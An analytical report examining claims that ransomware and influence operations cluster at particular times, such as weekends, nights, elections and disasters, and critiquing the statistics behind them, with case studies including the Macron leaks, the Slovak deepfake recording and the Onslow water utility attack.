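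Leak sites are pages on which ransomware gangs name victims and threaten to publish their data. In *Analyzing Concentration, Temporal Routines and Targeting in Public Ransomware Leak Site Data*, Müller and Yannikos (2026) collected 27,629 posts by 325 groups and found about half as many posts per day at weekends as on weekdays, a ratio of 0.51. Help Net Security's *Ransomware in 2026* (2026) reports that the risk-rating firm Black Kite found 84.1% of postings on weekdays. Positive Technologies' *Ransomware operators' workday* (2026) summarises a Ransomnews study of 16,699 posts, of which 16% appeared at weekends. All three counts draw on many of the same sites, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

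*Ransomware Operators Keep Business Hours. The Data Proves It* (Paganini, 2026) misreports the Ransomnews result. It opens with an "84% drop", apparently from the 84% of posts that appear on weekdays. The Ransomnews study counted 3,080 posts on Mondays and 1,189 on Sundays, a drop of 61% from the busiest day to the quietest.

A leak-site post records when a gang chose to publicise a victim. Müller and Yannikos state that their results reflect disclosure and allow no conclusions about when attacks happen. Sophos found that in nearly half of the cases with confirmed data theft, attackers had published the data within 19.5 days of stealing it, so a post can easily fall on a different weekday from the attack. Sadayappan and colleagues point out that gangs usually post only victims who have refused to negotiate or pay. Some posts are also invented or recycled. If weekend victims pay more often,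 leak sites would under-represent weekend attacks.

Paganini advises defenders to schedule the lighter shift on Tuesday instead of the weekend because Tuesday is among the busiest days for posts. The posts cannot show when the lighter shift should be.

An apparently new count can also repeat an earlier one. Writing for the security company Darktrace, Heinemeyer (2026) states in *Why Most Ransomware Attacks Occur "After Hours"* that encryption begins after hours or at the weekend in 76% of infections, but gives no data. The figure matches FireEye's 2020 result to the percentage point, so it is probably a repeat. ITPro's article on Arctic Wolf nevertheless cites it as separate research that supports the new finding. The same article gives Semperis' 2024 figure as 72%.

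The ratios below use each record's own window. Nearly all of these companies sell round-the-clock protection or recovery, so they have a reason to prefer the dramatic number.

| Record | What it counts | Window | Share inside | Share of time | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semperis, 2024 | Victims' recollections | Weekends and holidays | 86% | 31.5% | 13 |
| Semperis, 2025 | Victims' recollections | Weekends and holidays | 52% | 31.5% | 2.4 |
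| FireEye, in ITPro | Investigated cases | Outside working hours | 76% | 70% | 1.3 |
| FireEye, in ITPro | Investigated cases | Weekends | 27% | 28.6% | 0.9 |
| Sophos | Investigated cases | Outside working hours | 88.1% | 70% | 3.1 |
| Sophos | Investigated cases | Weekends | Close to 29% | 28.6% | About 1 |
| Halcyon | Alerts, May 2026 | Weekends | 17.7% | 32% | 0.45 |
| Müller and Yannikos | Leak-site posts | Weekends | 17% | 28.6% | 0.5 |

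### Seasons and growth

Claims about the Christmas season need a further check because a rising trend can look like a seasonal peak. Darktrace (2021) reported 30% more attempted ransomware attacks over the holiday season than in an average month, in each year from 2018 to 2020. It also reported 70% more attempts in November and December than in January and February.

Suppose the number of recorded attempts grows by 5.5% every month, because there are more attacks, more customers reporting them, or both. November and December would then be 29% above the year's monthly average and 71% above that year's January and February, matching both of Darktrace's figures without any holiday effect. There may still have been a holiday effect, but detecting it would require removing the trend, for instance by comparing December with the months on both sides of it.

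Müller and Yannikos found a similar pattern in leak-site posts, with a high in December and a low in January. They standardised the counts within each year, which removes differences between years but leaves any growth during the year. They noted that the pattern varied a good deal from year to year and might come from the dataset.

Ransomnews found a different peak, in October, with 611 posts in 2024 and 1,029 in 2025. Some month has to be the busiest, and two years of data are weak evidence of a seasonal pattern. A single day can also distort a total. On 24 February 2025 gangs posted 263 victims, against an average of 23 a day, so a window around that date would show a surge.

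### Attacks after mergers and layoffs

Semperis also reported that 60% of ransomware attacks followed a "material" corporate event, such as a merger, a stock-market listing or a round of layoffs, and called such times the period of highest risk. The year before, it reported that 63% of victims were attacked during such an event. "After" and "during" describe different windows, and "after" has no obvious end, so an attack years after a merger could count toward the 60%.

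The missing base rate is the share of similar organisations that went through such an event in the same period, whether or not they were attacked. The rate-ratio formula works here too, with *f* as that share. If 30% of comparable organisations had an event, those organisations were attacked 3.5 times as often as the rest. If 60% did, both groups were attacked equally often. If 75% did, organisations with an event were attacked half as often as the rest. Layoffs and acquisitions are common enough that any of these shares could be right.

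Another figure in the survey suggests that respondents interpreted the question loosely. More than 40% of those who reported an attack after an event named a stock market flotation. That is about a quarter of all the attacked organisations, which is hard to believe because few organisations ever go public and the survey included schools, governments and hospitals.

Even a high ratio would not show why attacks cluster. The FBI's three merging companies suggest that some gangs do look for deals, but a merger also joins two networks. Simon Hodgkinson, a former security chief at BP who advises Semperis, points out that the buyer takes on the other company's weaknesses before anyone has fixed them. Until they are fixed, the danger would exist even if no criminal followed merger news. A better study would take a list of companies that merged and compare their rate of attacks over a set period,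 such as six months, with their own rate before the deal and with the rate at similar companies that did not merge.

### Waiting, working hours or slow detection

The only strong cluster in the investigators' records is at night. At least three mechanisms can produce this pattern, the most obvious being that attackers wait for staff to go home. FireEye's Kelli Vanderlee said only that some attackers "possibly intentionally" chose nights and weekends to slow the response.

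Attackers have working hours too. Müller and Yannikos cite research on the Conti gang, which expected most of its members to work a five-day week. A person who works from nine to six in Moscow is working from 2 a.m. to 11 a.m. in New York in summer, so two-thirds of that shift falls outside New York working hours. The same shift falls entirely within working hours in Berlin. Grouping victims by time zone can separate the explanations. If the peak stays at the same hour on the victims' clocks, attackers are timing attacks to the victims' schedules. If it stays at the same hour in universal time (UTC), the cause is probably the attackers' own schedule or one set in software.

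Halcyon's alerts fail that test. In May 2026, 41% of them came between 8 p.m. and midnight US Eastern time, but Halcyon noted that the spike begins at midnight UTC, as it had before the clocks changed. If criminals were waiting for Americans to leave the office, the spike should have started an hour earlier in UTC after the change.

The Sophos results fit deliberate waiting better than a Moscow office day, which would have made the American morning busy. The busiest period was from 11 p.m. to 3 a.m. local time, when 37.1% of attacks began, nearly three times the hourly rate of the rest of the day. The four quietest hours all fell between 6 a.m. and noon. But Sophos pooled victims from many countries, and not every gang works from Russia, so this evidence is only suggestive.

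Defenders' working hours also matter, because investigators mostly see attacks that succeeded. Suppose criminals try equally often at every hour, and staff stop half of the attempts during the day but only a tenth at night. Successful attacks would then be 1.8 times as common at night, even though no attacker had chosen the hour. That is more than enough to explain FireEye's ratio of 1.3. To explain Sophos' 3.1, staff would have to stop at least two-thirds of daytime attempts, even if they stopped none at night, and that would be difficult for small firms.

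Comparing data theft with encryption helps separate deliberate timing from the effect of the attackers' time zone, which applies to both. If gangs were merely keeping their own hours, both steps should cluster equally. Sophos found 78.85% of data theft outside business hours, a ratio of 1.6, against 3.1 for ransomware. We would expect this difference if criminals wait for an empty office before encrypting, because encryption reveals the intrusion while theft is quiet. However, the two figures may not come from the same set of cases, and theft can take long enough to run into the day.

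Intruders can wait for night more easily than for Saturday. Sophos puts the median time from the start of an attack to its detection at three days and thinks intruders are probably moving as fast as they can. Most gangs therefore seem to have little room to wait for a weekend, let alone a public holiday. The median doesn't rule out rare patient attackers, though, and a simple count gives an attack on a dental practice the same weight as one that shuts down a fuel pipeline. The largest attacks could be timed differently from typical ones without changing any of these ratios.

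### Influence operations and the searchlight problem

Influence operations, unlike ransomware attacks, don't announce themselves, so researchers have to search for them. They search hardest when they expect to find something, so the count depends on when they look. Suppose ten operations are active every month. A small team finds two in an ordinary month and eight in the month of a major event, when it has extra money and analysts. The recorded rate ratio is 4, although the number of active operations never changed.

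Trackers miss some ransomware gangs' posts, even though the gangs want them seen. When Müller and Yannikos merged two public trackers, each lacked more than 8% of the combined list. People who run covert networks try to avoid detection, and the share of these networks that researchers miss is unknown and probably larger in quiet months.

Choosing cases by the event creates a related problem. Stockwell's list of crises with AI-related falsehoods shows that the two often occur together, but it cannot show that such falsehoods are rarer in ordinary weeks, because it covers only crises. The finding that inauthentic accounts produced 40% of one strand of speculation after the Liverpool parade would be more informative alongside the figure for a normal day's news. If such accounts produce 35% of angry speculation about immigration on an ordinary day, the parade changed their share little.

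Dates need the same care here as with leak sites. The day a platform announces that it has removed a network marks the end of an investigation. Better dates are when the accounts opened, when they first pushed the story in question, and when their activity rose above its normal level. Prepositioned accounts may open years before their activity rises, so counts by opening date and by peak activity can point to different windows.

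A research team can correct for searching harder during uncertain periods. The simplest way is to fix the search terms, platforms and hours of work in advance, then apply them unchanged to quiet weeks picked at random. If that is impossible, the team can report how many hours it spent searching in each period. Two operations found in 50 hours is the same hourly rate as eight found in 200. But dividing by hours probably overcorrects, since the easiest operations to find turn up first.

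Two teams that work separately can also estimate the total number of operations, including those both missed, with a method ecologists use to count animals. If one team finds 30 operations, the other finds 20, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 30 × 20 / 10, or 60. Comparing estimates from inside and outside a window shows whether the total rose or only the share that somebody noticed. If the teams follow the same tips, their lists overlap too much and the estimate comes out too low.

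### A checklist for claims of a surge

These questions apply to any statement that attacks surge, spike or double at a particular moment:

1. What did somebody count: attempts, alerts, successful attacks, publications, or people who remember an attack?
2. What share of the time does the window cover, in the exact period of the count, and what rate ratio follows?
3. How many cases are there, and could one gang or one campaign account for most of them?
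4. Did the analysts choose the window before they looked at the dates, or pick the busiest stretch afterwards?
5. Was the total already rising, so that any later month would look worse than an earlier one?
6. Whose clock do the times follow, and does the peak move with the victims' time zone?
7. Were defenders slower, or researchers keener, during the window than outside it?
8. If the claim concerns an event such as a merger, when does "after" end, and how many similar organisations had the same event and no attack?
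9. Is the number a new measurement, or an old one under another company's name?

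## Assessing the election window: the last days and the count

Election dates are usually public long in advance, so an attacker can prepare for a vote as carefully as for a holiday weekend. In the last days before the vote, defenders have little time to rebut a false story. On voting day, they have little time to repair anything, because some voters who find a polling place closed will not come back. During the count, which runs until officials certify the result, defenders have no final result to point to, and the lead may change.

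| Phase | Attack that suits it | What to check beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Last days | Publishing stolen documents or a fake recording | Who can answer late on a Friday night, and where voters will see the answer |
| Voting day | Bomb threats, false messages about where to vote | Who can move a polling place or extend its hours |
| Count | False claims of fraud, attacks on results websites | How many ballots officials will count late, and whom those ballots probably favour |

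A defender also has to distinguish foreign operations from domestic claims, because the remedies differ. Governments can expose foreign agents who pose as local voters, or charge them with crimes. A candidate who wrongly claims victory does so openly, and officials can usually only answer with evidence. Foreign and domestic activity can be hard to tell apart. *Securing US Elections from Nation-State Adversaries* (Smith, 2024) reports that in 2020 an Iranian group posed as the Proud Boys, a far-right American organisation, and sent emails telling Florida residents to "vote for Trump or else!" Foreign accounts also repeat opinions that citizens already hold. Senator Marco Rubio told a hearing in September 2024 that treating such repetition as interference can stigmatise those citizens (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*).

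### The Macron leaks

The French presidential election of 2017 is among the best documented cases of a leak in the last days of a campaign. Emmanuel Macron, a centrist, faced Marine Le Pen of the far-right National Front in the second round on Sunday 7 May. On the evening of Friday 5 May, somebody published 15 gigabytes of files from Macron's campaign, including 21,075 emails. This was a hack-and-leak, which means stealing private documents and publishing them to influence opinion. Jeangène Vilmer (2019), in *The “Macron Leaks” Operation*, gives the fullest account.

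Fraudulent emails began reaching the campaign in December 2016. One that offered advice on cyberattacks seemed to come from Mounir Mahjoubi, the campaign's digital manager, but the sender's address left a letter out of his name. The thieves got into the accounts of at least five people, including a speechwriter, the treasurer and two members of parliament. The most recent stolen email was dated 24 April, the day after the first round, so the thieves still had access 11 days before the release.

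A smaller attack came first. On Wednesday 3 May, two hours before the last televised debate, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted two forged documents suggesting that Macron had an offshore bank account. Just before 11 p.m. Le Pen said on air that she hoped nobody would discover such an account. Journalists soon showed that the documents were fake, but the same user promised on Friday morning that more would follow. That evening went as follows:

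- **7:37 p.m.** William Craddick, founder of the American website Disobedient Media, tells Twitter users to expect a major leak.
- **7:59 p.m.** Links to the files appear on a text-sharing site, and at 8:35 p.m. on 4chan.
- **8:49 p.m.** Jack Posobiec, an American pro-Trump activist with 111,000 followers, shares them under the hashtag #MacronLeaks.
- **9:31 p.m.** WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, spreads the links worldwide.
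- **10:00 p.m.** The campaign alerts the broadcasting regulator, which emails television and radio stations at 11:30 p.m. and asks them not to repeat election information from online platforms.
- **11:40 p.m.** Florian Philippot, vice-president of Le Pen's party, joins in.
- **11:56 p.m.** The campaign publishes its reply.
- **Midnight.** Election silence begins, a legal ban on campaigning that lasts 44 hours, until the last polls close.

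The hashtag appeared in almost half a million tweets within a day. The data scientist Emilio Ferrara identified nearly 18,000 automated accounts that took part. Many were created shortly before the US election of 2016, fell silent after it, and resumed in early May 2017. That looks like prepositioning, although nobody has established who controlled the accounts.

### The campaign's defence

Macron's campaign had assumed for months that hackers would read its email. France's national cybersecurity agency had run a workshop for political parties in October 2016, which every invited party except the National Front attended, and visited the campaign's headquarters the following February to warn the staff. Staff used email only for trivial and logistical matters, encrypted apps for confidential ones, and face-to-face conversations for sensitive ones. Each week Mahjoubi's team sent colleagues screenshots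 of the latest fraudulent addresses. The campaign also told the press about the hacking attempts, so the public had already heard of them when the files appeared.

Mahjoubi's team also fed the hackers false accounts and documents to waste their time. One email in the leak, about scrapping Airbus military aircraft in favour of Boeings, was copied to "bill.trumendous@cia.gov", an address named after a character in a French spy comedy. Jeangène Vilmer believes the campaign planted it as a joke at the hackers' expense.

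At 11:56 p.m. the campaign replied that hackers had taken the files weeks earlier, that the people circulating them had added forgeries, and that the real documents showed normal campaign operations. The next day the election commission asked the media not to report the contents and reminded them that spreading false information could be a crime. Most traditional outlets complied, according to CSIS's *Successfully Countering Russian Electoral Interference* (2018), a shorter account also by Jeangène Vilmer.

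The confusion over fakes gave voters reason to doubt genuine documents. A journalist who spent a year on the files estimated that about 80% were genuine. One of Macron's colleagues later said that the obvious fakes had let the campaign pass off real emails as forgeries, including one about laying off as many employees as possible after 5 May. An election authority could not copy this tactic, because its defence depends on people believing what it publishes.

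### Why the leak failed

Macron won with 66.1% of the vote, and polls had put him above 60% before the leak appeared. To change the result, the leak would have had to cut his share by 16 points in less than two days, so almost any defence would have looked successful.

Other factors probably also limited the effect of the Macron leak. The files held nothing scandalous, and somebody had added crude forgeries about cocaine. Most of the people spreading the leak were foreigners writing in English. Of the 1,654 accounts that the researcher Nicolas Vanderbiest counted as important in spreading it, 76% were not French. By Saturday morning most of the popular tweets were in French, and more of them mocked the leak or linked it to Russia. CSIS cites the Finnish researcher Mika Aaltola's five-stage model of election meddling, in which professional media pick up stolen material after its release and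 make it respectable, a stage the Macron files never reached.

The case also shows how hard it is to tell why an attacker chose a particular moment. The hour looks deliberate because it left the campaign little time to respond. But until late January, polls had predicted a second round between Le Pen and François Fillon, both friendlier to Russia than Macron, who became a front-runner only in February. Anyone working for Russia would therefore have started late and might have run out of time. One of Macron's colleagues suggested instead that President Putin only wanted to show what he could do.

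France named no culprit for years. Guillaume Poupard, head of the cybersecurity agency, said in June 2017 that the attack was so simple that practically anyone could have carried it out. In April 2025 the French Foreign Ministry, in *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service* (2025), blamed APT28, a hacking group run by Russian military intelligence, for attempts to destabilise the 2017 elections. The statement does not mention Macron's campaign, but AFP (2025) reported that the accusation covers it. Jeangène Vilmer thought the thieves and the publishers might have been different people with a shared interest. If so, someone other than Russia may have chosen Friday evening.

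### Do silence rules help the attacker?

Downing and Ahmed (2019), in *#MacronLeaks as a "warning shot" for European democracies*, argue that election silence has become a weakness. Politicians and established media could not comment on the leak, and unreliable sources filled the gap. Their analysis of the social media discussion is better evidence of who dominated it than of what voters believed.

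Jeangène Vilmer sees a disadvantage for the attacker too, because such a late leak has little time to spread. On the night of the release, WikiLeaks tweeted that it was "too late to shift the election". The late timing also made people suspicious.

A simple model shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a false story appears *L* hours before the vote and takes *a* hours on average to reach a voter. The rebuttal appears *d* hours after the story and takes another *b* hours on average to reach a voter. If each spreads at a steady rate, and *L* is greater than *d*, the share of voters who have heard the story but not the rebuttal when they vote is

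(1 − *e*^(−*L*/*a*)) · *e*^(−(*L*−*d*)/*b*)

Let *a* and *b* both be 24 hours, and *d* be 4 hours, which is about how long Macron's campaign took to respond. The attacker does best by releasing the story about 17 hours before the vote, which leaves 30% of voters misled. Releasing it 48 hours before leaves 14%, because the rebuttal has time to reach more voters. Releasing it two hours before leaves 8%, because few people have heard the story. If the rebuttal takes 12 hours instead of 4, the largest share of voters the attacker can mislead rises from 30% to 41%.

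If a 44-hour silence blocks every rebuttal and the story still spreads as fast as before, releasing it at the start of the silence misleads 84%. If the silence blocks rebuttals but also keeps the story off television and out of the newspapers, so that it spreads ten times more slowly, the figure is 17%, lower than with no silence at all. On these invented numbers, silence helps the defender if it slows the story to less than about a fifth of its usual speed.

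Conditions in France in 2017 favoured a pre-election media silence. Broadcasters and newspapers held back, and in a survey that year 75% of people trusted news from traditional media, while only 25% trusted news on social networks. Defenders in other countries should ask how many voters get their news from sources that ignore such a ban.

### The Slovak recording

Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023 came closer to the dangerous case. Two days before the vote, an AI-generated recording spread in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the election with the journalist Monika Tódová. IPI's *Fake voices of Europe* reports that Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister and prominent pro-Kremlin politician, posted it on Telegram at 12:05 a.m. on 28 September.

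Šimečka and Tódová immediately denied that the recording was genuine. But Schneier writes in *Deepfake Election Interference in Slovakia* that a 48-hour pre-election silence made it hard to debunk widely. Facebook's owner, Meta, also had a rule against manipulated media, but it covered only video, and the recording was audio. Šimečka's party then lost to that of Robert Fico, who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine, and commentators asked whether this was the first election that a deepfake had swung.

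De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) argue in *Beyond the deepfake hype* that asking whether the recording changed the result overlooks most of what happened. Pro-Russian websites had been active in Slovakia since at least 2010. Before the vote, only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government, and more than half believed stories about election manipulation. Much of the suspicion about the recording came from exit polls that had put Šimečka ahead, but distrustful Fico supporters were less willing to talk to pollsters. Exit polls are also a strange basis for claiming that the recording changed the result, because they question people who have already voted, after any effect the recording had on their votes.

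The recording's known audience was small compared with the margin of victory. A fact-checker told The Dial (*How to Deepfake an Election*) that more than 100,000 people had seen it on Facebook and at least 30,000 on Instagram. Fico's party won by about 148,000 votes. Each voter who switched between the top two parties would change the gap by two, so erasing the lead would have required about 74,000 people to switch, more than half of that audience.

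This reassurance is limited because the recording also travelled by Telegram and chain email, where nobody could count the audience. In addition, an effect far too small to change which party came first could still have changed the government, because Fico governed in coalition with a small nationalist party that won about 5.6% of the vote, just above the 5% needed to enter parliament.

The evidence for the opposing view is weaker. Afifi, in *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation*, argues that the recording played a key role by mobilising disenchanted voters, but calls the analysis speculative because data were lacking. De Nadal and Jančárik also acknowledge the danger. They point out that several prominent politicians, though not Fico, shared the recording, and that a politician can spread a fake while claiming to believe it.

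### The 48 hours before and the 48 hours after

The Slovak case shaped how American officials and companies saw the 2024 presidential election. At the September 2024 Senate hearing, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, cited Slovakia and said that "the most perilous moment" would probably come 48 hours before the vote. Senator Mark Warner, the committee's Democratic chairman, agreed but added that the 48 hours after the polls closed could be "equally if not more significant", particularly if the race was close. *US Senate committee questions tech executives about election threats* (Paul, 2024) reports that Meta and Microsoft both said they would label a deepfake of a candidate that appeared just before the vote, and that Meta might also limit its spread.

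Both warnings were forecasts. Smith's relied on one election whose lesson is disputed, and Warner's on a general point about close results. In his written testimony, Smith also described foreign operations that ran for months before the vote. In late August 2024, a Russian group that Microsoft calls Storm-1516 released a staged video of supposed Kamala Harris supporters attacking a supposed Donald Trump supporter. It drew at least five million impressions, which count displays, not people. In September the group released another video, which falsely accused Harris of a hit-and-run. Both videos found an audience before the last two days of the campaign.

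Some Russian fakes did come later and aimed at the voting itself. A video that appeared to show someone destroying Trump ballots in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, came out 12 days before the vote, and local officials rebutted it the same day. Before Germany's federal election in February 2025, videos appeared to show Leipzig ballots that omitted the far-right AfD and someone in Hamburg shredding AfD votes. Two days before the vote, German authorities blamed them on a Russian influence campaign. Such videos may discourage people from taking part before the vote, and afterwards they give the losing side a reason to reject the result.

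### Threats on voting day

On 5 November 2024, hoax bomb threats reached polling places in several US states, including Georgia, Michigan, Arizona and Wisconsin. The FBI said that none was credible and that many appeared to come from Russian email domains. In Fulton County, Georgia, which contains most of Atlanta, police dealt with more than 30 threats. Officials briefly evacuated a few polling places and kept some open late to make up for the lost time.

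Anyone can open an account with a Russian email provider, so the domains alone do not show who sent the threats. Georgia's Republican secretary of state blamed Russia, and the Russian embassy denied it. Whoever sent the threats, the people running a polling place had to decide within minutes whether to evacuate, and somebody had to have the authority to extend voting hours.

The direct loss was small, since half an hour is about 4% of Georgia's 12-hour voting day and many voters can wait or return. But Fulton County votes heavily Democratic, so a longer closure there would have hurt Democrats more than Republicans. In a close state, that imbalance would have given whoever lost a grievance. Three days after voting ended, emailed threats made election offices in Maryland evacuate while staff were counting mail ballots.

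### Why the leader changes during a count

Partial results arrive in batches that differ from one another, so they are not a random sample of votes. Small rural districts often finish before big cities. In-person and mail votes go through different procedures, and the law may set when staff can start processing each. Supporters of different parties also choose different ways of voting.

Suppose a million people vote: 600,000 in person, who favour candidate A by 60% to 40%, and 400,000 by mail, who favour candidate B by 70% to 30%. B wins by 520,000 to 480,000. If staff count the in-person votes first, A leads by 120,000 with 60% of the vote counted. Each 100 mail ballots then cut A's lead by 40, so B draws level only after 300,000 of them, when 90% of all votes have been counted. If staff count the same votes with the mail ballots first, B leads throughout.

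A candidate who is behind can still win if

*m* · *U* > lead

where *U* is the number of uncounted ballots and *m* is the candidate's margin among them, as a fraction. In the example, after the in-person votes, *m* is 0.4 and *U* is 400,000. Their product is 160,000, which is larger than A's lead of 120,000, so A is not safe. Officials who publish the number of uncounted ballots, by type and place, let anyone do this sum. Officials who publish only the percentage counted invite people to treat the current leader as the winner.

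The 2020 US presidential count followed this pattern. During the pandemic far more Democrats than Republicans voted by mail, and Pennsylvania law did not let staff open mail ballots before Election Day. Early on Wednesday, the day after the election, Trump led the state by more than 600,000 votes. Joe Biden, who won about three-quarters of the 2.6 million mail ballots, passed Trump on Friday and won the state by about 80,000 votes. In Florida, which processed mail ballots early, Biden led at first but Trump won.

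Trump declared victory in the early hours of 4 November 2020 and later described the shift toward Biden as the count continued as fraud. Trump and allied groups lost about 60 lawsuits, and William Barr, Trump's own attorney general, said the Justice Department had found no fraud that could have changed the outcome. On 6 January 2021 Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol while Congress was counting the electoral votes. The dispute was domestic, and those claiming fraud did so openly.

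Democrats have misread unfinished counts too. After Trump won in 2024, some of Harris's supporters posted that 20 million votes had disappeared. They had compared the complete 2020 total with an unfinished 2024 count. California, as usual, was taking weeks to count its votes. Harris had already conceded and the claim faded, which suggests that the losing candidate's conduct matters as much as the shift in the count.

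A foreign operation tried to use the 2020 count. In 2021, US prosecutors charged two Iranians with, among other things, breaking into an American media company's systems before the election and trying to use them the day after it. They could have published false stories through the company, but the attempt failed because the FBI had already warned the company. No court has tried the charges, but the attackers appear to have saved their access for a high-stakes moment.

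### When the results system itself is in doubt

Honduras held a presidential election on 30 November 2025. With just over half of the tally sheets processed, Nasry Asfura led Salvador Nasralla by 515 votes, and the public results website then stopped updating for long periods. Nasralla alleged that an algorithm had altered the data while the website was not updating. President Trump, who had endorsed Asfura, accused Honduran officials of trying to change the result. The electoral council blamed technical problems. It reviewed thousands of inconsistent tally sheets and, on 24 December, declared Asfura the winner by less than a percentage point.

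The fault caused an outage at about as good a moment as an attacker could have chosen, because the lead was tiny and changing, and both sides could read the outage as proof of cheating. A defender therefore needs a second way to publish results, such as posting each polling station's signed tally, whether or not anyone plans an attack.

Romania's 2024 presidential election involved both an attack on election systems and a social media campaign, and the two are easy to confuse. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had barely registered in polls, won the first round on 24 November. Intelligence documents that the president declassified on 4 December described more than 85,000 attempts to break into election computer systems. But a recount had already supported the first-round result, and nobody showed that an intruder had changed a vote.

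The Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December, two days before the second round, because of how Georgescu's campaign had been run. The same documents described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active two weeks before the vote. Nearly 800 of them dated from 2016 and had done little until then. If the documents are right, this is a clear case of prepositioning. The government suspected Russia. Romanian journalists later reported that a campaign paid for by a mainstream party had ended up promoting Georgescu, so it is still disputed whether the whole effort was directed from abroad.

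### The midterms of November 2026

False claims about the US midterm elections on 3 November 2026 appeared almost as soon as voting began. *False accusations and unverified claims quickly spread about Election Day voting* (PBS News, 2026), an Associated Press report, found voting problems in parts of the country but no verified malfeasance in the hours before polls closed.

The largest rumour began when ballot scanners malfunctioned in Westchester County, New York, delaying the count there until at least Wednesday. Baseless theories followed that Democrats or their allies were suppressing Republican votes. AP's *US Midterm Polls* (2026) reports that the Republican congressman seeking re-election there said there had been "no shenanigans". A denial from the candidate whom the supposed plot would have harmed is more convincing than one from the officials under suspicion, so officials can arrange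 before voting day for both parties to have witnesses at any repair.

Some voters in Fulton County reported texts about changes of polling place. The county had not sent them, and election watchdogs could not say who had or whether the sender meant to deceive anyone. The texts may have been a foreign operation, a domestic trick or a mistake, but in each case the county's first task was to tell voters the right address.

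The disputes lost force after Democrats won sweeping victories. News From The States' *Election denialism losing steam as Trump flip flops on accepting midterm results* (2026) describes an Arizona county official telling fellow Republicans the next day that election denialism had to stop. Wide margins are a likely reason. A late batch of ballots from one county can't overturn a result when the lead is bigger than the batch, so there is no reversal for a rumour about a scanner to explain. But the report appeared only eight days after the vote, and one official's warning doesn't show what voters believe.

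### Has a timed release changed a result?

Nobody has shown that a release in the last days changed who won any of these elections. The margin in France was too wide to support such a claim, and the evidence from Slovakia is too thin. Romania's result changed because the court responded to a campaign that had lasted for weeks, without proof of how many votes the campaign had moved.

Failing to find an effect is weak evidence that there was none, particularly in a close race. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, and the margin for the change between two such polls is about 4.4 points. These polls could not reliably detect a release that moved 2% of voters, but a shift of that size could have been several times what was needed to decide the election in Honduras. Researchers could compare people who voted early with those who voted after a release, but the two groups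 differ in other ways, and Slovakia had almost no early voting.

The leak with the strongest claim to have mattered came well before the last 48 hours. WikiLeaks began publishing emails stolen from John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, on 7 October 2016, within an hour of the release of a recording in which Trump boasted of groping women. It kept publishing them in batches until the vote. The American press therefore had a month to report on the emails, whereas the French press had only a few hours with Macron's before election silence began. Clinton lost the three decisive states by fewer than 80,000 votes in all, about half a percent of the votes cast there. The leak could plausibly have had an effect of that size, but no survey could confirm or rule it out.

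## Assessing the disaster window

Institutions usually have less warning of a disaster than of an election, but attackers do too. In disasters, methods that need little preparation, such as false stories or fraudulent aid claims, are much better documented than attacks on networks.

### What a disaster changes for the defender

After a disaster, the people in a small utility or county office who would investigate a strange login may be busy reconnecting pumps and phones, and may be away from their usual equipment. According to Route Fifty's *Don't make a bad situation worse*, a 2015 guide for local governments, flooded buildings and blocked roads lead staff to use cloud services, and some may open file-sharing accounts that the IT department does not control.

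Power and network failures can disable the tools that would detect an intruder, and they give every fault an innocent explanation. Suppose a county has ten unexplained outages in an ordinary year and an attacker causes one of them, so each outage has a 10% chance of being an attack. In the week after a hurricane, the county has 200 outages. Even if attackers are ten times as active that week, the chance that any one outage is an attack falls to about one in a thousand. A repair crew that blames the storm will almost always be right, so a real attack could go unnoticed for days. Investigators can't examine all 200 outages, but they can look at the few that the storm does not explain, such as a server that kept its power and lost its files.

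Officials also have to trust strangers. A county may need a debris contractor by the next morning, and a family whose papers burned still needs money for a hotel. Neither has time for the usual checks, such as references, site visits and original documents, but waiving them helps dishonest applicants as much as honest ones.

### The attack on Onslow's water utility

The Onslow attack is the usual example of a cyberattack timed to a natural disaster. Hurricane Florence came ashore in North Carolina on 14 September 2018, and Tropical Storm Michael crossed the state on 11 October. SecureWorld (2018) reports that the utility was busy tracking boil-water orders after the two storms.

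Emotet, the program that let the attackers in, had been in the network for nine days when it launched the Ryuk ransomware on 13 October. WWAY's *Hackers hit Onslow County utility with ransomware attack* reports that staff thought they had Emotet under control, then called in outside specialists when it persisted. The specialists were still working on the problem when Ryuk began to spread. Disconnecting the utility from the internet did not stop Ryuk because it was spreading from machine to machine inside the network.

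| Function | After the attack |
|---|---|
| Water and wastewater | Ran without interruption, with staff operating the plants by hand |
| Customer data | Safe in an outside company's cloud system |
| Payments | Continued by phone, at kiosks and at the main office |
| Phones | Mostly worked |
| Email | Stopped |
| New accounts, service orders, engineering, personnel | Continued by hand |
| Internal databases | Many needed rebuilding from nothing |

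The utility refused to pay. Its chief executive, Jeffrey Hudson, argued that a ransom would fund crime and perhaps terrorism, and would not prevent another attack. The FBI agreed that victims should not pay. According to Winant (2019), in *ONWASA*, by January 2019 the utility had spent about $277,000 on recovery and new defences and was 80 to 90% back to normal. Staff were still printing service orders each morning because they had taken the computers out of the trucks.

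Running the Onslow plants by hand protected the public, as manual operation did when hackers disabled automated controls at two New Jersey water systems in the summer of 2026 (Redmond, 2026, *Cyberattack targets 2 NJ municipal water systems*). But it also ties up staff. In April 2019, one Onslow plant still had no remote control and needed operators on site. It is unclear whether the ransomware or the storm was to blame, though Galina Antova, co-founder of the industrial security company Claroty, wrote in SecurityWeek's *What the Onslow Water and Sewer Authority Can Teach About Responsible Disclosure* that the malware had not reached the networks that run the plants.

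Hurricane Florence did make the attack on ONWASA worse. Winant (2019) reports in *ONWASA '99 percent' back to normal after cyber attack* that the utility kept its backups at a water reclamation plant, which the hurricane flooded. The same ransomware might have done far less damage a month before the storm. This would be true even if the attackers had not known it was coming.

### Did the attackers choose the storm?

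Hudson thought the attack's timing was deliberate. He argued that it was too great a coincidence for hackers to have chanced on a military community's water system straight after two storms, and in April 2019 he said, "I don't believe in coincidence." Cyber Security Hub's *Cyber Criminals Launch Ransomware Attack on Water Utility in Hurricane Ravaged N.C* quotes his earlier argument at length.

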